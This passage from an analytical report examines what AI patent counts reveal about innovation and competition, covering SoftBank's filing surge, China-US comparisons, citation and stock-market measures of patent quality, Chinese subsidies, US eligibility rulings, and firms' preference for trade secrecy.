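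| IBM (US) | 601 | 220 | 821 |

This ranking does not measure how close a company is to general AI. State Grid, which distributes electricity, would rank second if only the last two years were counted. WIPO links its filings to running the grid, predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and planning infrastructure. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT set off the boom, had 35 filings worldwide and ranks far below the top 25.

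Ownership is also widely spread. The ten owners in the table account for only about 15 percent of the patent families published in 2024 and 2025. This is at least as consistent with thousands of organisations using AI in their own businesses as with a contest among a few leaders.

Depending on the ranking, the leader in AI patents is SoftBank, Samsung, Google, Nvidia or IBM. For AI as a whole, IFI CLAIMS puts Samsung first in 2025 with 2,162 applications worldwide, ahead of Huawei with 1,822 and Google with 1,672. For generative AI, it puts Google first and Samsung fifth. For agentic AI, Nvidia leads with 225, but Google has 222 and Microsoft 217, so a slightly different list of keywords could easily change the order. Fang and colleagues, who count patents granted by the US patent office since 1976, find IBM and Microsoft ahead in almost every branch of AI.

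The two largest countries differ in who owns their AI patents. According to *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI) brief on the same study, a few large private companies dominate American AI patenting, which remains concentrated around San Francisco and in the north-east. In China, universities and state-owned companies rank alongside Tencent and Baidu, and the share of AI patents from outside the pioneering cities nearly doubled over the period. China's national total therefore combines patents from organisations that do not compete with one another in the ordinary commercial sense, such as Tsinghua University and the electricity grid operator.

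### One company's effect on a national trend

SoftBank owned 7 generative AI patent families at the end of 2023 and 2,985 two years later. It filed nearly all of them in 2023, and patent offices published them in 2025. Largely because of these families, Japan's total rose from 398 families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, an annual growth rate of 210 percent, by far the highest among the leading countries. If all the families SoftBank added came from Japan and were published in 2025, the rest of the country produced about 857 that year, and Japan's growth rate without SoftBank was about 47 percent. That is lower than the rates for the United States (92 percent), Germany (85), Britain (69), China (64) and India (63).

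SoftBank accounts for roughly a sixth of the worldwide increase in generative AI patent families between 2024 and 2025. Without it, the number of families would have grown by about 85 percent instead of 100 percent.

WIPO attributes SoftBank's filings to a strategic turn towards AI, and mentions the company's computing centres, its Japanese language model, its investment in OpenAI and its role in the American data-centre project Stargate. Stargate fits this explanation poorly because its backers announced it in January 2025, more than a year after SoftBank had filed.

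The closest thing to the company's own account comes from its founder, Masayoshi Son. Fortune (2023) reported that Son claimed at a shareholders' meeting in June 2023 that he had come up with more than 600 inventions since the previous October. He described pitching ideas to ChatGPT and going back and forth until its response was favorable. After several dozen rounds, he "felt great because my idea was praised as feasible and wonderful". Teams stood by around the clock to receive the results. TelecomTV's *In the quest for AI immortality, Son also rises* gives the number as 630 in eight months, or about 2.6 a day, and adds that Son had set up and staffed five offices to file the patents.

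Neither article links these inventions to the families that WIPO later counted, and the 2,985 families are nearly five times the 630 inventions. The timing does match, however. Applications are usually published 18 months after filing, so families published from January 2025 onwards would date from July 2023 onwards, just after the meeting. If the link is real, much of Japan's apparent surge began with one executive's brainstorming and a large team of patent staff. The surge would then reflect some effort, but it would be weak evidence of how much AI research Japan was doing. Son's remarks also give no sign that SoftBank was responding to a rival's patents.

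### China's lead in AI and its lead in everything else

Stanford HAI credits China with 74.2 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States with 12.1 percent. Its report gives two different American totals, 15,290 and about 15,920, so the shares are safer to use than the counts. In generative AI, China-based inventors accounted for more than 43,000 of the roughly 56,700 patent families published in 2024 and 2025, or about 76 percent.

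China also leads in patent applications across all fields, with about 49 percent of the 3.9 million filed worldwide in 2025, so much of its lead in AI may reflect a general habit of patenting. The ratio of Chinese to American patents gives a rough test of this.

| Measure | Chinese patents per American patent |
|---|---|
| Applications in all fields, 2025 (Xinhua) | 3.9 |
| Grants in all fields, 2023 (Fang and colleagues) | 3.9 |
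| AI grants, 2023 (Fang and colleagues) | 3.8 |
| AI grants, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | 6.1 |
| AI grants, 2010–2023 combined (Fang and colleagues) | 1.0 |

On the broad definition that Fang and colleagues use, China's patent office granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the American office 48,197. AI made up a similar share of all grants in both countries, 20.5 percent in China and 21.2 percent in the United States, so China's larger number of patents overall explains all of the gap. On Stanford HAI's narrower definition, it explains only a good part of the gap, because China's lead in AI patents is about one and a half times its lead in patents overall. The sources also cover different years and assign patents to countries differently. Fang and colleagues go by the office that granted the patent, so a patent that Samsung obtains from the American office counts as American.

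The last row of the table shows that the comparison depends on the period. China's patent office has granted more AI patents than the US office each year since 2020, but from 2010 to 2023 the two granted almost the same number, about 652,000 in China and 660,000 in the United States.

AI's share of a country's patents is better evidence of growing effort than raw totals compared between countries. A general subsidy or an official filing target raises the number of AI patents and other patents alike, so it leaves the share roughly unchanged. Between 2014 and 2023, AI's share rose from 3 percent to 20.5 percent in China and from 15 percent to 21.2 percent in the United States. This suggests that Chinese applicants turned towards AI much more sharply than American ones, though the shares could also have risen because applicants relabelled software as AI or because subsidies targeted AI in particular.

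The recent trend in generative AI patents slightly favours the United States. China's patent families grew 64 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, the same rate as the world total, so its share hardly changed. American families rose from about 1,185 to more than 4,380, increasing their share from about 8 percent to nearly 12 percent.

Adjusting for population changes the order again. South Korea had 14.3 AI grants per 100,000 inhabitants in 2024, followed by Luxembourg with 12.3, China with 7.0, the United States with 4.7 and Japan with 4.3. Luxembourg has fewer than 700,000 people, so about 80 patents put it in second place.

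The overlap between the kinds of thing two countries patent is a somewhat better guide to rivalry than these rankings, none of which measures it directly. This approach follows Griliches's suggestion about identifying a firm's competitors. Stanford HAI compared the mix of technical codes in each country's AI patents and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. Most countries' portfolios resemble both the American and the Chinese one. India and Australia overlap with each by close to 80 percent, while Denmark, with its wind turbines, overlaps with the American portfolio by 52 percent and the Chinese by 45. Fang and colleagues likewise find that planning, vision and hardware are the largest branches in both the United States and China. The two countries could therefore be competing across most of the field. But codes as broad as "data processing" would also show a large overlap between companies that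 sell entirely different products.

### What the publication lag hides

WIPO dates each patent family by its first publication. Given the usual lag between filing and publication, families published in 2025 were filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024. The doubling between 2024 and 2025 therefore reflects a change in filing around 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. WIPO's first report had correctly predicted such a wave from the length of the lag. This is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT's success led to a rush of patenting, but it covers only 2023 and 2024, even though the report appeared in mid-2026.

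Later developments are mostly missing from the figures. OpenAI released its first model that reasons step by step before answering in late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap competitor in early 2025. Applications that other companies filed in response would normally have been published from spring 2026 onwards, after WIPO's series ends.

Counting by filing date avoids this shift but creates a false decline at the end of the series, because the most recent applications are not yet public. If a company files 100 applications every month and each becomes public exactly 18 months later, a count at the end of July 2026 would include 1,200 from 2024 and only 100 from 2025, even though the company's filing rate had not changed.

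The IFI CLAIMS total may be incomplete. The company says the 209,518 applications were filed in 2025, but it published the figure in July 2026, when most applications first filed after January 2025 would still have been secret. Some are published sooner, for instance because they follow up an older filing. IFI CLAIMS may instead have counted applications published in 2025. But then SoftBank, with nearly 3,000 generative AI families that year, should have ranked above Samsung, with 2,162, unless IFI CLAIMS uses a definition of AI that excludes many of SoftBank's families. If the count is by filing date, it will rise as more applications become public.

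Grants lag further behind because examination takes years. American AI grants were about 7 percent lower in 2025 than in 2023, according to IFI CLAIMS. This decline more likely reflects changes in the patent system as a whole than a loss of interest in AI among American companies. Fang and colleagues noted that American grants fell after 2020 in AI and other fields alike, and *IFI spring newsletter 2026* (2026) reports that grants in all fields dipped again in 2025.

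Patent grants had already proved misleading in language technology. American patents on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, peaked at 7,930 in 2020 and then declined moderately. The figures up to 2023 made the field look past its best, even though American companies were building the models behind ChatGPT in those years.

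## Studies of whether more patents mean more invention

A raw count of patents gives a new method of training neural networks the same weight as a small change to a headset display. Economists have tried to correct for this by giving more weight to patents that later patents cite, that applicants pay to extend abroad, or that lift a company's share price. They have also studied how patent counts respond when a government or court changes the rewards for holding a patent.

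### Citations

Patents cite earlier patents on related inventions, and economists often use the number of citations a patent receives from later ones, called forward citations, as a rough measure of its influence. Stanford HAI credits American patents with 51.9 percent of the forward citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents with 29.8 percent. It contrasts the American figure with the country's share of AI patents granted in 2024, which was only 12.1 percent. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of 2024 grants would make the average American patent look nearly 11 times as influential as the average Chinese one.

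That calculation exaggerates the American lead. It counts citations to 15 years of patents, and the American share of grants was much higher earlier in the period, reaching 42.8 percent in 2015. Older patents have also had longer to collect citations. Suppose that all patents are equally good and each receives one citation a year. A country with 1,000 patents from 2015 would have 9,000 citations by the end of 2024, while a country with 3,000 patents from 2023 would have 3,000. The first country would hold 75 percent of the citations with a quarter of the patents.

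Stanford HAI's figures for uncited patents largely avoid this problem. It estimates that 19 percent of American AI patents still have no citation ten years after publication, compared with 32 percent of Japanese, 42 percent of South Korean and 44 percent of Chinese ones. The estimate multiplies together the shares of patents that remain uncited through each successive period. If 30 percent of patents receive their first citation in year one, and 20 percent of the remainder do so in year two, then 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent, are still uncited after two years. A patent from 2023 contributes only to the calculation for its first year or so, so young patents are not counted as uncited after ten years. But the Chinese figure for the later years depends on patents from before 2015, when China's AI patenting was still small.

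Home bias is harder to remove. In every country, most citations go to domestic patents, so a country's citation total depends on how many patents its applicants file later and how many references each one contains. American applicants must disclose the relevant earlier work they know of. Higham, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2021), in *Patent Quality*, studied US patents granted from 2001 to 2004, which contained an average of 7.2 references to earlier patents from applicants and 5.0 from examiners. A patent office that recorded only the examiners' references would produce fewer than half as many citations per patent. Home bias can also favour China, because Chinese applicants now file far more patents that could cite Chinese ones.

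The US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, or NCSES (2026), corrects its index of highly cited patents for the age of the patent, the technology and the patent office. To correct for the office, it counts a citation from a patent with a long list of references for less than one from a patent with a short list. The index seems a better basis for international comparison than a share of all citations. Missing records are still a problem. The technical documentation, Science-Metrix's *Patent and trademark indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026), lists national offices with known gaps in PATSTAT, the European database that Stanford HAI also uses.

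Higham and colleagues question whether citations identify the best patents at all. They compared four common measures of quality: citations added by applicants, citations added by examiners, renewal for the full term, and the stock market's reaction to the grant. For the citation and stock-market measures, they took the top tenth of patents handled by each group of examiners and paired each with a similar patent from outside the top tenth. For renewals, they paired patents that lapsed early with similar ones that ran the full term. They then checked whether patents that did well on one measure also tended to do well on the others.

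The two kinds of citation agreed most closely with each other. Renewals overlapped slightly with all the other measures, and stock-market values showed "a striking lack of agreement" with them. Higham and colleagues conclude that there is no single best measure of quality. A country could therefore lead in citations and trail in commercial value, or the reverse, and both figures could be correct.

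### Which country draws on the other's patents

Two Stanford publications appear to disagree about which country's patents cite the other's more. Stanford HAI reports that American filings cite Chinese patents often, while Chinese filings cite American patents far less. The SCCEI brief reports that Chinese AI inventors cite American patents more intensively than Americans cite Chinese ones.

Stanford HAI measures the flow of citations as a share of all citations to AI patents. The brief relies on Fang and colleagues, who measure each country's preference for foreign over domestic patents and adjust for how many patents of each kind exist. For Chinese AI patents, their index is

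(citations to US patents ÷ number of US patents) / (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents)

A value of 1 means Chinese inventors are as likely to cite a given American patent as a given Chinese one. The index for American patents swaps the two countries.

Both findings can be true. Suppose each country has the same number of patents available to cite. American patents make 10,000 citations, of which 9,000 go to American patents and 1,000 to Chinese ones. Chinese patents make only 1,000, of which 700 go to Chinese patents and 300 to American ones. The flow from American filings to Chinese patents is more than three times the reverse flow. But the index is 0.43 for China and 0.11 for the United States, so Chinese inventors have the stronger preference for foreign work.

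The two sources also define the citations differently. Fang and colleagues count citations from AI patents to patents of every kind and classify each patent by the office that granted it. Stanford HAI counts only citations to AI patents and, according to the appendix of Stanford HAI (2026), assigns each patent family to the country whose office granted it first. A Chinese company's invention would therefore count as American if the US office granted its patent first. If Chinese companies tend to seek American patents for their best inventions, this rule could credit some of China's most cited work to the United States.

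The adjusted index is the better measure of who learns from whom, because a raw flow mainly reflects how many references each country's patents contain. Neither measures learning directly, since an inventor may never have seen a patent that an examiner added. Examiners supplied about two-fifths of the references in the sample that Higham and colleagues studied.

Fang and colleagues find little sign that the two countries' AI research is separating, since the index has risen in both directions since about 2005. Chinese AI patents draw on American work more than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents draw on Chinese work less than other American patents do. The imbalance is larger in algorithms and data-heavy fields than in hardware. This suggests that American inventions were still the main reference point in the core of the field, at least among patents granted by 2023.

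### Families filed abroad

Filing in a second country costs money, so international patent families should contain fewer worthless inventions. WIPO counted 1,931 international families in generative AI in 2023 and 3,297 in 2025, a rise of 71 percent. The total number of generative AI families rose by about 170 percent over the same period, so the international share fell from roughly 14 percent to about 9 percent.

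WIPO gives two reasons for the low share. The first is that Chinese applicants, who produce most of the world's generative AI families, usually file only at home, so the world average falls as their volume grows. The second is that many of the families are very recent. Applicants often file at home first and add other countries later, so some of these families may yet become international. The 2023 families have also had more time to add countries since WIPO first counted them, so a fair comparison would look at each year's families at the same age.

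SoftBank's unusual batch of filings has little effect on the 2025 share. Even if none of its patent families were international, removing them would raise the share only to about 9.5 percent.

An international patent family is also a better sign of export plans than of technical merit. State Grid has little reason to seek a German patent on a method of managing China's electricity network, however good the method is. Dang and Motohashi, in a study of Chinese patent subsidies, cite evidence that Chinese firms that patent abroad are generally larger, younger and more export-oriented than those that patent only at home. A foreign filing does not always prove that the applicant was willing to pay for it, either, because Chinese local governments could continue for a time to subsidise granted patents, including foreign ones, as China IP Law Update (2021) noted.

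Counts of international patents also depend on how statisticians assign them to countries. NCSES divides each patent among countries according to where its inventors live, so a patent with two inventors in the United States and one in China counts as two-thirds American and one-third Chinese. This comes closer to measuring where research takes place than Stanford HAI's rule. By NCSES's count, India received 954 international AI patents in 2024.

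### Stock-market value

Share prices can reflect a patent's value within days of its grant, while citations take years to accumulate. In 2017 Leonid Kogan and colleagues published a method that uses share prices to estimate what a patent is worth to its owner. They measure how much the owner's shares outperformed the market in the days just after a grant, adjust for the normal noise in share prices, and multiply the extra return by the company's total market value. They divide the result among all the patents the company received that day, then scale it up because investors had already expected some of the applications to succeed.

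For example, suppose a company worth $10 billion receives two patents, and the grants account for an extra return of 0.1 percent. That return adds $10 million to the company's market value, or $5 million per patent. If investors had thought each application had a 50 percent chance of success, half of each patent's value was already in the share price, so each patent is worth $10 million. In the sample used by Higham and colleagues, the mean patent value was $12.0 million, the median $3.2 million and the maximum over $2.1 billion.

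Fang and colleagues used the existing American estimates and applied the same method to companies listed in China. They reasoned that if Chinese companies obtained AI patents mainly to collect subsidies, investors would react little when the patents were granted. In both countries, AI patents were worth more on average than other patents, in every branch of AI they examined. The average Chinese patent was worth less than the average American one, which they attribute to differences in market size and company values. They conclude that these results are hard to reconcile with the view that subsidies alone drive Chinese AI patenting.

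The finding is good evidence against the claim that nearly all Chinese AI patents are worthless, but many could still be poor. The method covers only listed companies, so it excludes universities and most start-ups. The SCCEI brief extends the stock-market premium to university patents, which the evidence does not support because universities have no share price.

Company size may also explain some of the premium. The method multiplies a return by a company's market value, so patents owned by giants such as Tencent or Microsoft tend to receive high values, and these companies own many AI patents. Higham and colleagues note that the link between these values and citations is much weaker after controlling for firm size. They also question how informative the values are for low-value patents, where noise may dominate.

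If a patent helps a company qualify for a tax break, it can raise the company's share price even if the invention is useless. This could inflate the estimated value of Chinese patents in general, but it would explain the extra value of AI patents only if they helped companies get tax breaks more than other patents did.

Fang and colleagues use citations to assess patents that have no market price. For the citations that private Chinese companies make in AI patents, they report figures of 0.321 to state-owned enterprises, 0.212 to research institutions and 0.467 to other private companies. They take this as evidence that patents from the state sector contain useful knowledge. But the figures add up to 1. If they are simple shares, they partly reflect how many patents each sector owns, and a large stock of mediocre patents could attract many citations.

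### Subsidies and targets in China

Shanghai and other relatively developed regions began paying companies to patent in 1999, and 29 of 30 provinces had similar programmes by 2007. In *Patent statistics*, Dang and Motohashi (2015) asked how far these payments distorted patent figures. They matched patent records with a government survey of large and medium-sized industrial companies so they could compare patents with research spending under different local policies.

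Some provinces' programmes refunded the filing fee, some paid towards the cost of examination, and others paid a reward once the patent office granted the patent. Rewards ranged from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 yuan in Tibet. A filing subsidy encourages applications with little chance of success, which examiners should reject. A reward for granted patents instead encourages companies to describe their inventions so narrowly that an examiner has little reason to object, even if competitors can easily work around the resulting patents.

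The manuscript version of the study estimates that subsidies raised a typical company's applications by 23 percent and its grants by 26 percent. The abstract of the published version puts the increase in patent counts at more than 30 percent. The increase in grants is more surprising, because analysts often count grants to exclude weak applications. Dang and Motohashi found that rewards for grants led companies to narrow their claims, the parts of a patent that define what it protects. They measured this by counting nouns in the claims, since each additional element limits a claim's scope. They could not use citations because the Chinese patent office did not document them.

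Even so, patent counts in the study rose and fell with research spending and financial output, so the subsidies had not made the counts meaningless. The subsidies' effect was also too small to explain the surge in domestic applications, which grew by about 30 percent a year from 1999 to 2009, or nearly fourteenfold in total. A one-off increase of 23 to 30 percent is about one year's growth at that rate. Dang and Motohashi also cite an earlier study by Li (2012), which found that promotion policies had raised the propensity to patent by as much as 160 percent. That would be a far larger distortion, but still much smaller than a fourteenfold increase.

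Researchers disagree about whether the subsidies raised or lowered patent quality. *China's patent explosion and its quality implications* judged quality by whether applicants withdrew their applications and owners renewed their patents, and found that promotion policies raised patent numbers but lowered average quality. Lin, Wu and Wu (2021), in *Could government lead the way?*, compared provinces from 1995 to 2010 and found that the number of patents and several measures of their quality rose with subsidies. The effect weakened over time and depended on growth in the number of experienced innovators rather than newcomers.

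The timing and type of subsidy may explain part of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues studied policies that mainly covered application costs, which could help a capable company that was short of cash, while Dang and Motohashi attributed narrower claims to rewards for granted patents. Provincial comparisons may also mislead because the more developed regions adopted subsidies first, and their patents might have improved anyway. The company-level study is more convincing on the number of patents because it compares them with each company's research spending.

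Subsidies can also change who owns patents. *Bureaucratic Bean Counting and Patent Subsidies* models InnoCom, a national programme that gives tax breaks to companies that qualify as high-technology firms, partly on the basis of their patents. Companies can buy patents to help them qualify, so an invention may end up with a firm that makes poor use of it. The study fitted its model to data and estimated that the programme reduced the average value of a patent by 321 yuan and the total revenue that patents could generate by about 42 percent. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that rankings of Chinese patent owners should be treated with caution, since a purchased patent is weak evidence of the buyer's own research.

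China IPR, a blog on Chinese intellectual property, summarises a 2021 article in *Nature Biotechnology* which found that patents filed near the end of the year received noticeably fewer citations. The article linked this drop to government planning and targets, which increased the number of patents but lowered their quality. A rush to meet annual quotas is a plausible explanation, since Chinese research is unlikely to get worse every December.

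### The end of the subsidies

In January 2021 the Chinese patent office announced that subsidies for filing and examination would end by June and subsidies for granted patents by 2025. Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022) reported that local governments had to cut the remaining aid by at least 25 percentage points a year. If subsidies explained most Chinese patenting, filings should have fallen sharply after these cuts.

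They did not, and China still received far more applications in 2025 than any other country. There are signs of a smaller effect. *Data*, a trade-press article in Managing IP, reported that Chinese companies filed less at major patent offices after the cancellation, and that local lawyers expected the drop to continue for years. Labarbe's *Plural pathways of adaptation* uses 1,792,943 patents to examine how listed Chinese companies responded to the 2021 reform, and describes responses that varied from firm to firm.

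According to National Law Review, Chinese grants of utility models, which protect smaller improvements and have less demanding requirements, fell by 27 percent in 2025, compared with 7 percent for invention patents. These figures don't isolate the effect of ending subsidies. They are consistent with companies no longer filing their least valuable applications, but the patent office had also begun examining utility models more strictly and was cracking down on irregular applications, which made up about 10 percent of all filings in 2025.

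The old subsidies are a poor explanation for the growth in Chinese generative AI patents since 2023, unless local governments ignored the timetable for phasing them out. Applicants filed most of the patent families published in 2025 at least two years after filing subsidies were due to end, and grant subsidies should have fallen to half their former level or less by the end of 2023. Tax breaks and internal company targets could still have contributed to the growth.

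### Eligibility rules in the United States

American courts can change the number of AI patents by changing what counts as a patentable invention. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected patents on a computerised method of reducing the risk that a party to a financial deal would fail to pay. It held that an abstract idea does not become patentable because a generic computer carries it out. Much AI consists of mathematics running on a computer, so the decision put many applications at risk.

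*Adjusting to Alice*, a 2020 report by the US patent office's economists, estimated that the chance of an eligibility rejection in an examiner's first decision rose by 31 percent in the 18 months after the *Alice* ruling in the technologies most exposed to it. The chance fell by 25 percent in the year after the office issued more permissive guidance in January 2019. Neither figure measures final grants, since applicants can rewrite their claims and try again. AI's share of American patents kept rising in the decade after the ruling, though *Alice* may have slowed the growth in AI patenting.

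In *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), a patent office review panel overturned the rejection of a Google DeepMind application as ineligible for a patent. The application described a way to train a model on a new task without the model losing its ability to do earlier ones. The panel accepted that the method improved how the model itself works, and it warned against excluding AI inventions as a category. The application still faced a separate rejection for obviousness.

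Any new filings that the September 2025 decision encouraged would normally become public only from about March 2027. Grants could increase sooner, because examiners can apply the decision to applications they already have. A rise in American AI grants in 2026 or 2027 could therefore result from a more lenient rule, without any increase in research.

*China and U.S. Signal Openness to AI Patents in the AI Race*, an article by the law firm Banner Witcoff, describes policy shifts towards AI patents in both countries and attributes them partly to efforts to support domestic AI industries. If so, belief in an AI race can raise the patent counts that people cite as evidence of the race.

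### Patenting to bargain

American semiconductor firms are the best-known case of patents growing faster than research. In surveys, these firms ranked patents among the less effective ways to profit from their inventions, yet they began to patent far more in the mid-1980s. *The Patent Paradox Revisited* (Hall and Ziedonis, 2001) investigated this by interviewing people in the industry and analysing 95 firms from 1979 to 1995. Patents per dollar of research spending roughly doubled between 1982 and 1992.

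Hall and Ziedonis traced the change to stronger patent rights. In 1982 Congress created a specialised appeals court that proved friendlier to patent owners, and several companies won large damages or court orders against infringers. A chip contains so many inventions that its manufacturer can hardly avoid infringing someone's patent, and if a court shut down the manufacturer's factory, an enormous investment would sit idle. Firms therefore built up portfolios so that they could threaten to countersue or trade licences on better terms. Firms with more capital tied up in factories patented more heavily, which is consistent with this explanation.

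Hall and Ziedonis called the result "patent portfolio races". The rising patent count in this industry reflected competition for bargaining power, though much of the bargaining ended in agreements to share technology. AI developers with billions of dollars in data centres could face similar incentives, because a court order against a widely used model would be very costly and a large patent portfolio would help the developer negotiate.

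The study also found that stronger patents helped specialised chip designers enter the market, and interviewees from these younger firms stressed the value of patents in attracting venture capital. If start-ups file patents to impress investors, an investment boom will also increase patenting, and the two trends together will be weaker evidence of an AI race than two independent signs would be.

### The case that Chinese patents have improved

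Defenders of Chinese patents argue that studies of the early subsidy years are out of date. The stock-market premium is the most direct recent evidence on AI patents, and citations to research papers also support their view. Stanford HAI counts Chinese contributions to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, up from 33 in 2021, while the American figure fell from 64 to 46. Paper citations have their own biases, but patent subsidies could not have caused this change.

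Evidence on Chinese patents in general is also favourable. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) found that Chinese science now contributes a larger share of the scientific papers behind Chinese patents than American science does. The result held when the study excluded papers in low-impact journals, so it does not merely reflect citations of weak Chinese papers. American science still contributed more in some fields in 2025, including biotechnology. VoxChina's *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, which covers all applications for invention patents in China from 1985 to 2019, reports that knowledge from Chinese organisations has become more important than that from foreign organisations operating in China.

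Greater reliance on domestic science is compatible with the finding that Chinese AI inventors still draw heavily on American patents, because that finding is limited to AI patents, while the reliance on domestic science was measured from papers cited across all technologies. It does not settle the question of quality, because home bias would also increase domestic citations as Chinese science expands. Still, together with the stock-market results, the evidence makes it likely that the best Chinese AI patents have improved considerably. The evidence is weaker for typical patents, which make up most of any count.

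### How far the measured effects could change the comparison

Subsidies, rewards for granted patents, annual targets, looser eligibility rules and portfolio building can all raise patent counts without any increase in invention. But the measured effects are too small to explain the recent surge in generative AI patents. If patents per dollar of research doubled over ten years, as they did in semiconductors, that would add about 7 percent a year to patent counts, or 15 percent over two years. Most of the 170 percent growth in generative AI patent families must have another cause, such as more research, a change in what applicants call AI, or a new willingness to file large batches of untested ideas.

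The same effects could matter much more for comparisons between countries. A rough test is to divide China's count of granted AI patents by the estimated effect of subsidies and leave the American count unchanged.

| Assumed effect of subsidies on Chinese grants | Chinese AI grants per American grant, 2023 (Fang and colleagues) | Chinese AI grants per American grant, 2024 (Stanford HAI) |
|---|---|---|
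| None | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| 26 percent increase | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 160 percent increase | 1.5 | 2.3 |

China keeps its lead in every row, but the size of the lead depends heavily on which estimate is used. The last row probably understates the lead, because it applies an upper estimate for applications in the 2000s to grants made after many subsidies had ended. Adjusting for differences in value would be more useful, but it would require values for patents owned by universities and unlisted companies, which the stock-market method cannot estimate.

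## Surveys and company records: patents or secrecy

Subsidies and filing targets inflate patent counts, but secrecy lowers them, because a laboratory that finds a better way to train a model can keep the method to itself. American firms have told researchers for decades that they value secrecy more than patents for much of what they invent. OpenAI, which has filed few patents, seems to prefer secrecy too.

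### What a patent offers and what a secret offers

A patent owner can stop anyone from using the invention, including a competitor who thought of it independently, but must publish how it works. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Protection needs no application and lasts as long as the secret does. But the law forbids only improper ways of obtaining the secret, such as theft or breach of contract. Orrick's *Protecting Trade Secrets* (2025), a law firm's guide for AI companies, explains that a claim depends on how someone discovered the secret, not on the technology itself. A competitor who reinvents the method can use it freely and may be able to patent it.

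A rough calculation shows when secrecy is worth more than a patent. Suppose a training method is worth $100 million a year to a laboratory while no competitor has it and will be obsolete in three years. If competitors have a 50 percent chance each year of discovering it by the year's end, secrecy is worth 100 + 50 + 25, or $175 million on average. A patent that the laboratory can enforce is worth the full $300 million, while an unenforceable one is worth about $125 million, because competitors can copy the method once the patent office publishes the application after 18 months. Patenting is the better choice only if the chance of enforcing the patent is above about 29 percent. If the method stayed useful for ten years, that threshold would fall to about 9 percent. The calculation leaves out legal fees and the wait for examination, which both favour secrecy.

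Secrecy is most attractive when technology changes quickly and infringement is hard to prove. Companies can also combine the two, patenting what customers can see and keeping the rest secret. According to *Who owns AI* (2020), patent protection in biotechnology encouraged companies to be more secretive by letting them claim ownership of what had previously counted as basic academic research. A rise in AI patents therefore doesn't show that AI companies are becoming more open.

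### Why training methods, data and weights suit secrecy

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Weights are the result of a method rather than an invention, so there is little to patent, and the same is true of most training data.

Sidney Wright, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, goes further and argues that much of an AI company's advantage is unpatentable under current American standards. Wright's examples are training data, model architecture, tuning methods and the knowledge of which approaches failed. This seems right for data and for failed approaches, since nobody can patent a failed experiment, even though knowing about it could save a competitor months of computing. But it seems too strong for architectures and tuning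 methods. Foley & Lardner, another law firm, points out that the US patent office's guidance included training a neural network as an example of an eligible invention, and the *Desjardins* panel accepted a training method in 2025.

The harder problem with patents on training methods is detecting infringement. A patent owner has to show that a competitor carried out the claimed steps, but outsiders see only the finished model's responses, which may look much the same whichever method produced them. A court can order the competitor to open its records, but the patent owner first needs plausible grounds for suing. Foley & Lardner therefore advises companies to patent features that outsiders can detect. If AI companies follow this advice, patent counts will include many interfaces and product features and relatively few of the training methods that make one model better than another.

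Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta does with Llama. Anyone can then inspect the model's architecture, which makes some kinds of infringement easier to spot. But WIPO distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release the training code and data. An open-weight developer can still keep the most useful parts of its method secret.

### What firms have told researchers

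Economists at Yale ran the first large American survey on the choice between patents and secrecy. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research executives in 130 lines of business in manufacturing how well different methods protected the advantage from new processes and products. They answered on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

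| Method of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Being first (lead time) | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |

Secrecy scored higher than patents for processes but lower for products. Levin and colleagues thought this was because firms want to advertise and sell a new product, which lets competitors examine it. A firm can keep a manufacturing process inside its factory. Training a model is a similar process. The model is a product, but customers of a hosted service use it without having a copy, so its developer can advertise it and still hide how it works. Secrecy probably protects such a model better than it protected most products in 1987.

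The drug industry was the only one in which a majority of executives rated product patents as more effective than every other method. The average score was 6.5 for drugs and 3.4 for computers. Levin and colleagues attribute this to the ease of checking whether two molecules are identical. It is much harder to decide whether parts of two complex systems do the same work in substantially the same way. By this reasoning, patents would probably protect a language model less effectively than a drug, because a language model is a complex system.

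These scores are opinions on a scale with no fixed meaning, so one executive's 4 may be another's 5. The sample also excluded companies without publicly traded securities. Levin and colleagues suspected that patents mattered more to start-ups, which often have no sales force and may have nothing else to sell.

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. The laboratories answered a more concrete question: for what share of their innovations had each method been effective? For products, the average was about 51 percent for secrecy and 35 percent for patents. For processes, it was 51 and 23 percent. Secrecy had apparently overtaken patents for products as well, although the comparison with 1987 is loose because the question changed. The National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures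 in Context* (2026) cites the same study on firms' other uses of patents, such as blocking competitors, bargaining with them and raising their costs.

Both surveys concentrated on manufacturers. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Innovation and Appropriability*, analysed US Census Bureau surveys from 2008 to 2015, which went to more than 40,000 firms a year across the economy. Around two-thirds of the firms in their sample called patents unimportant, and on average firms rated trade secrets well above them. The ratings matched what firms did, which eases some of the doubts about opinion surveys. Mezzanotti and Simcoe also found no systematic link between a firm's age and its use of patents. This is evidence that the average start-up does not rely on patents more than older firms do.

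*Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, gives 2022 survey figures for software. The survey covers companies in the United States with at least ten employees that carried out or paid for research. The table shows the percentage of companies that rated each type of protection "very important".

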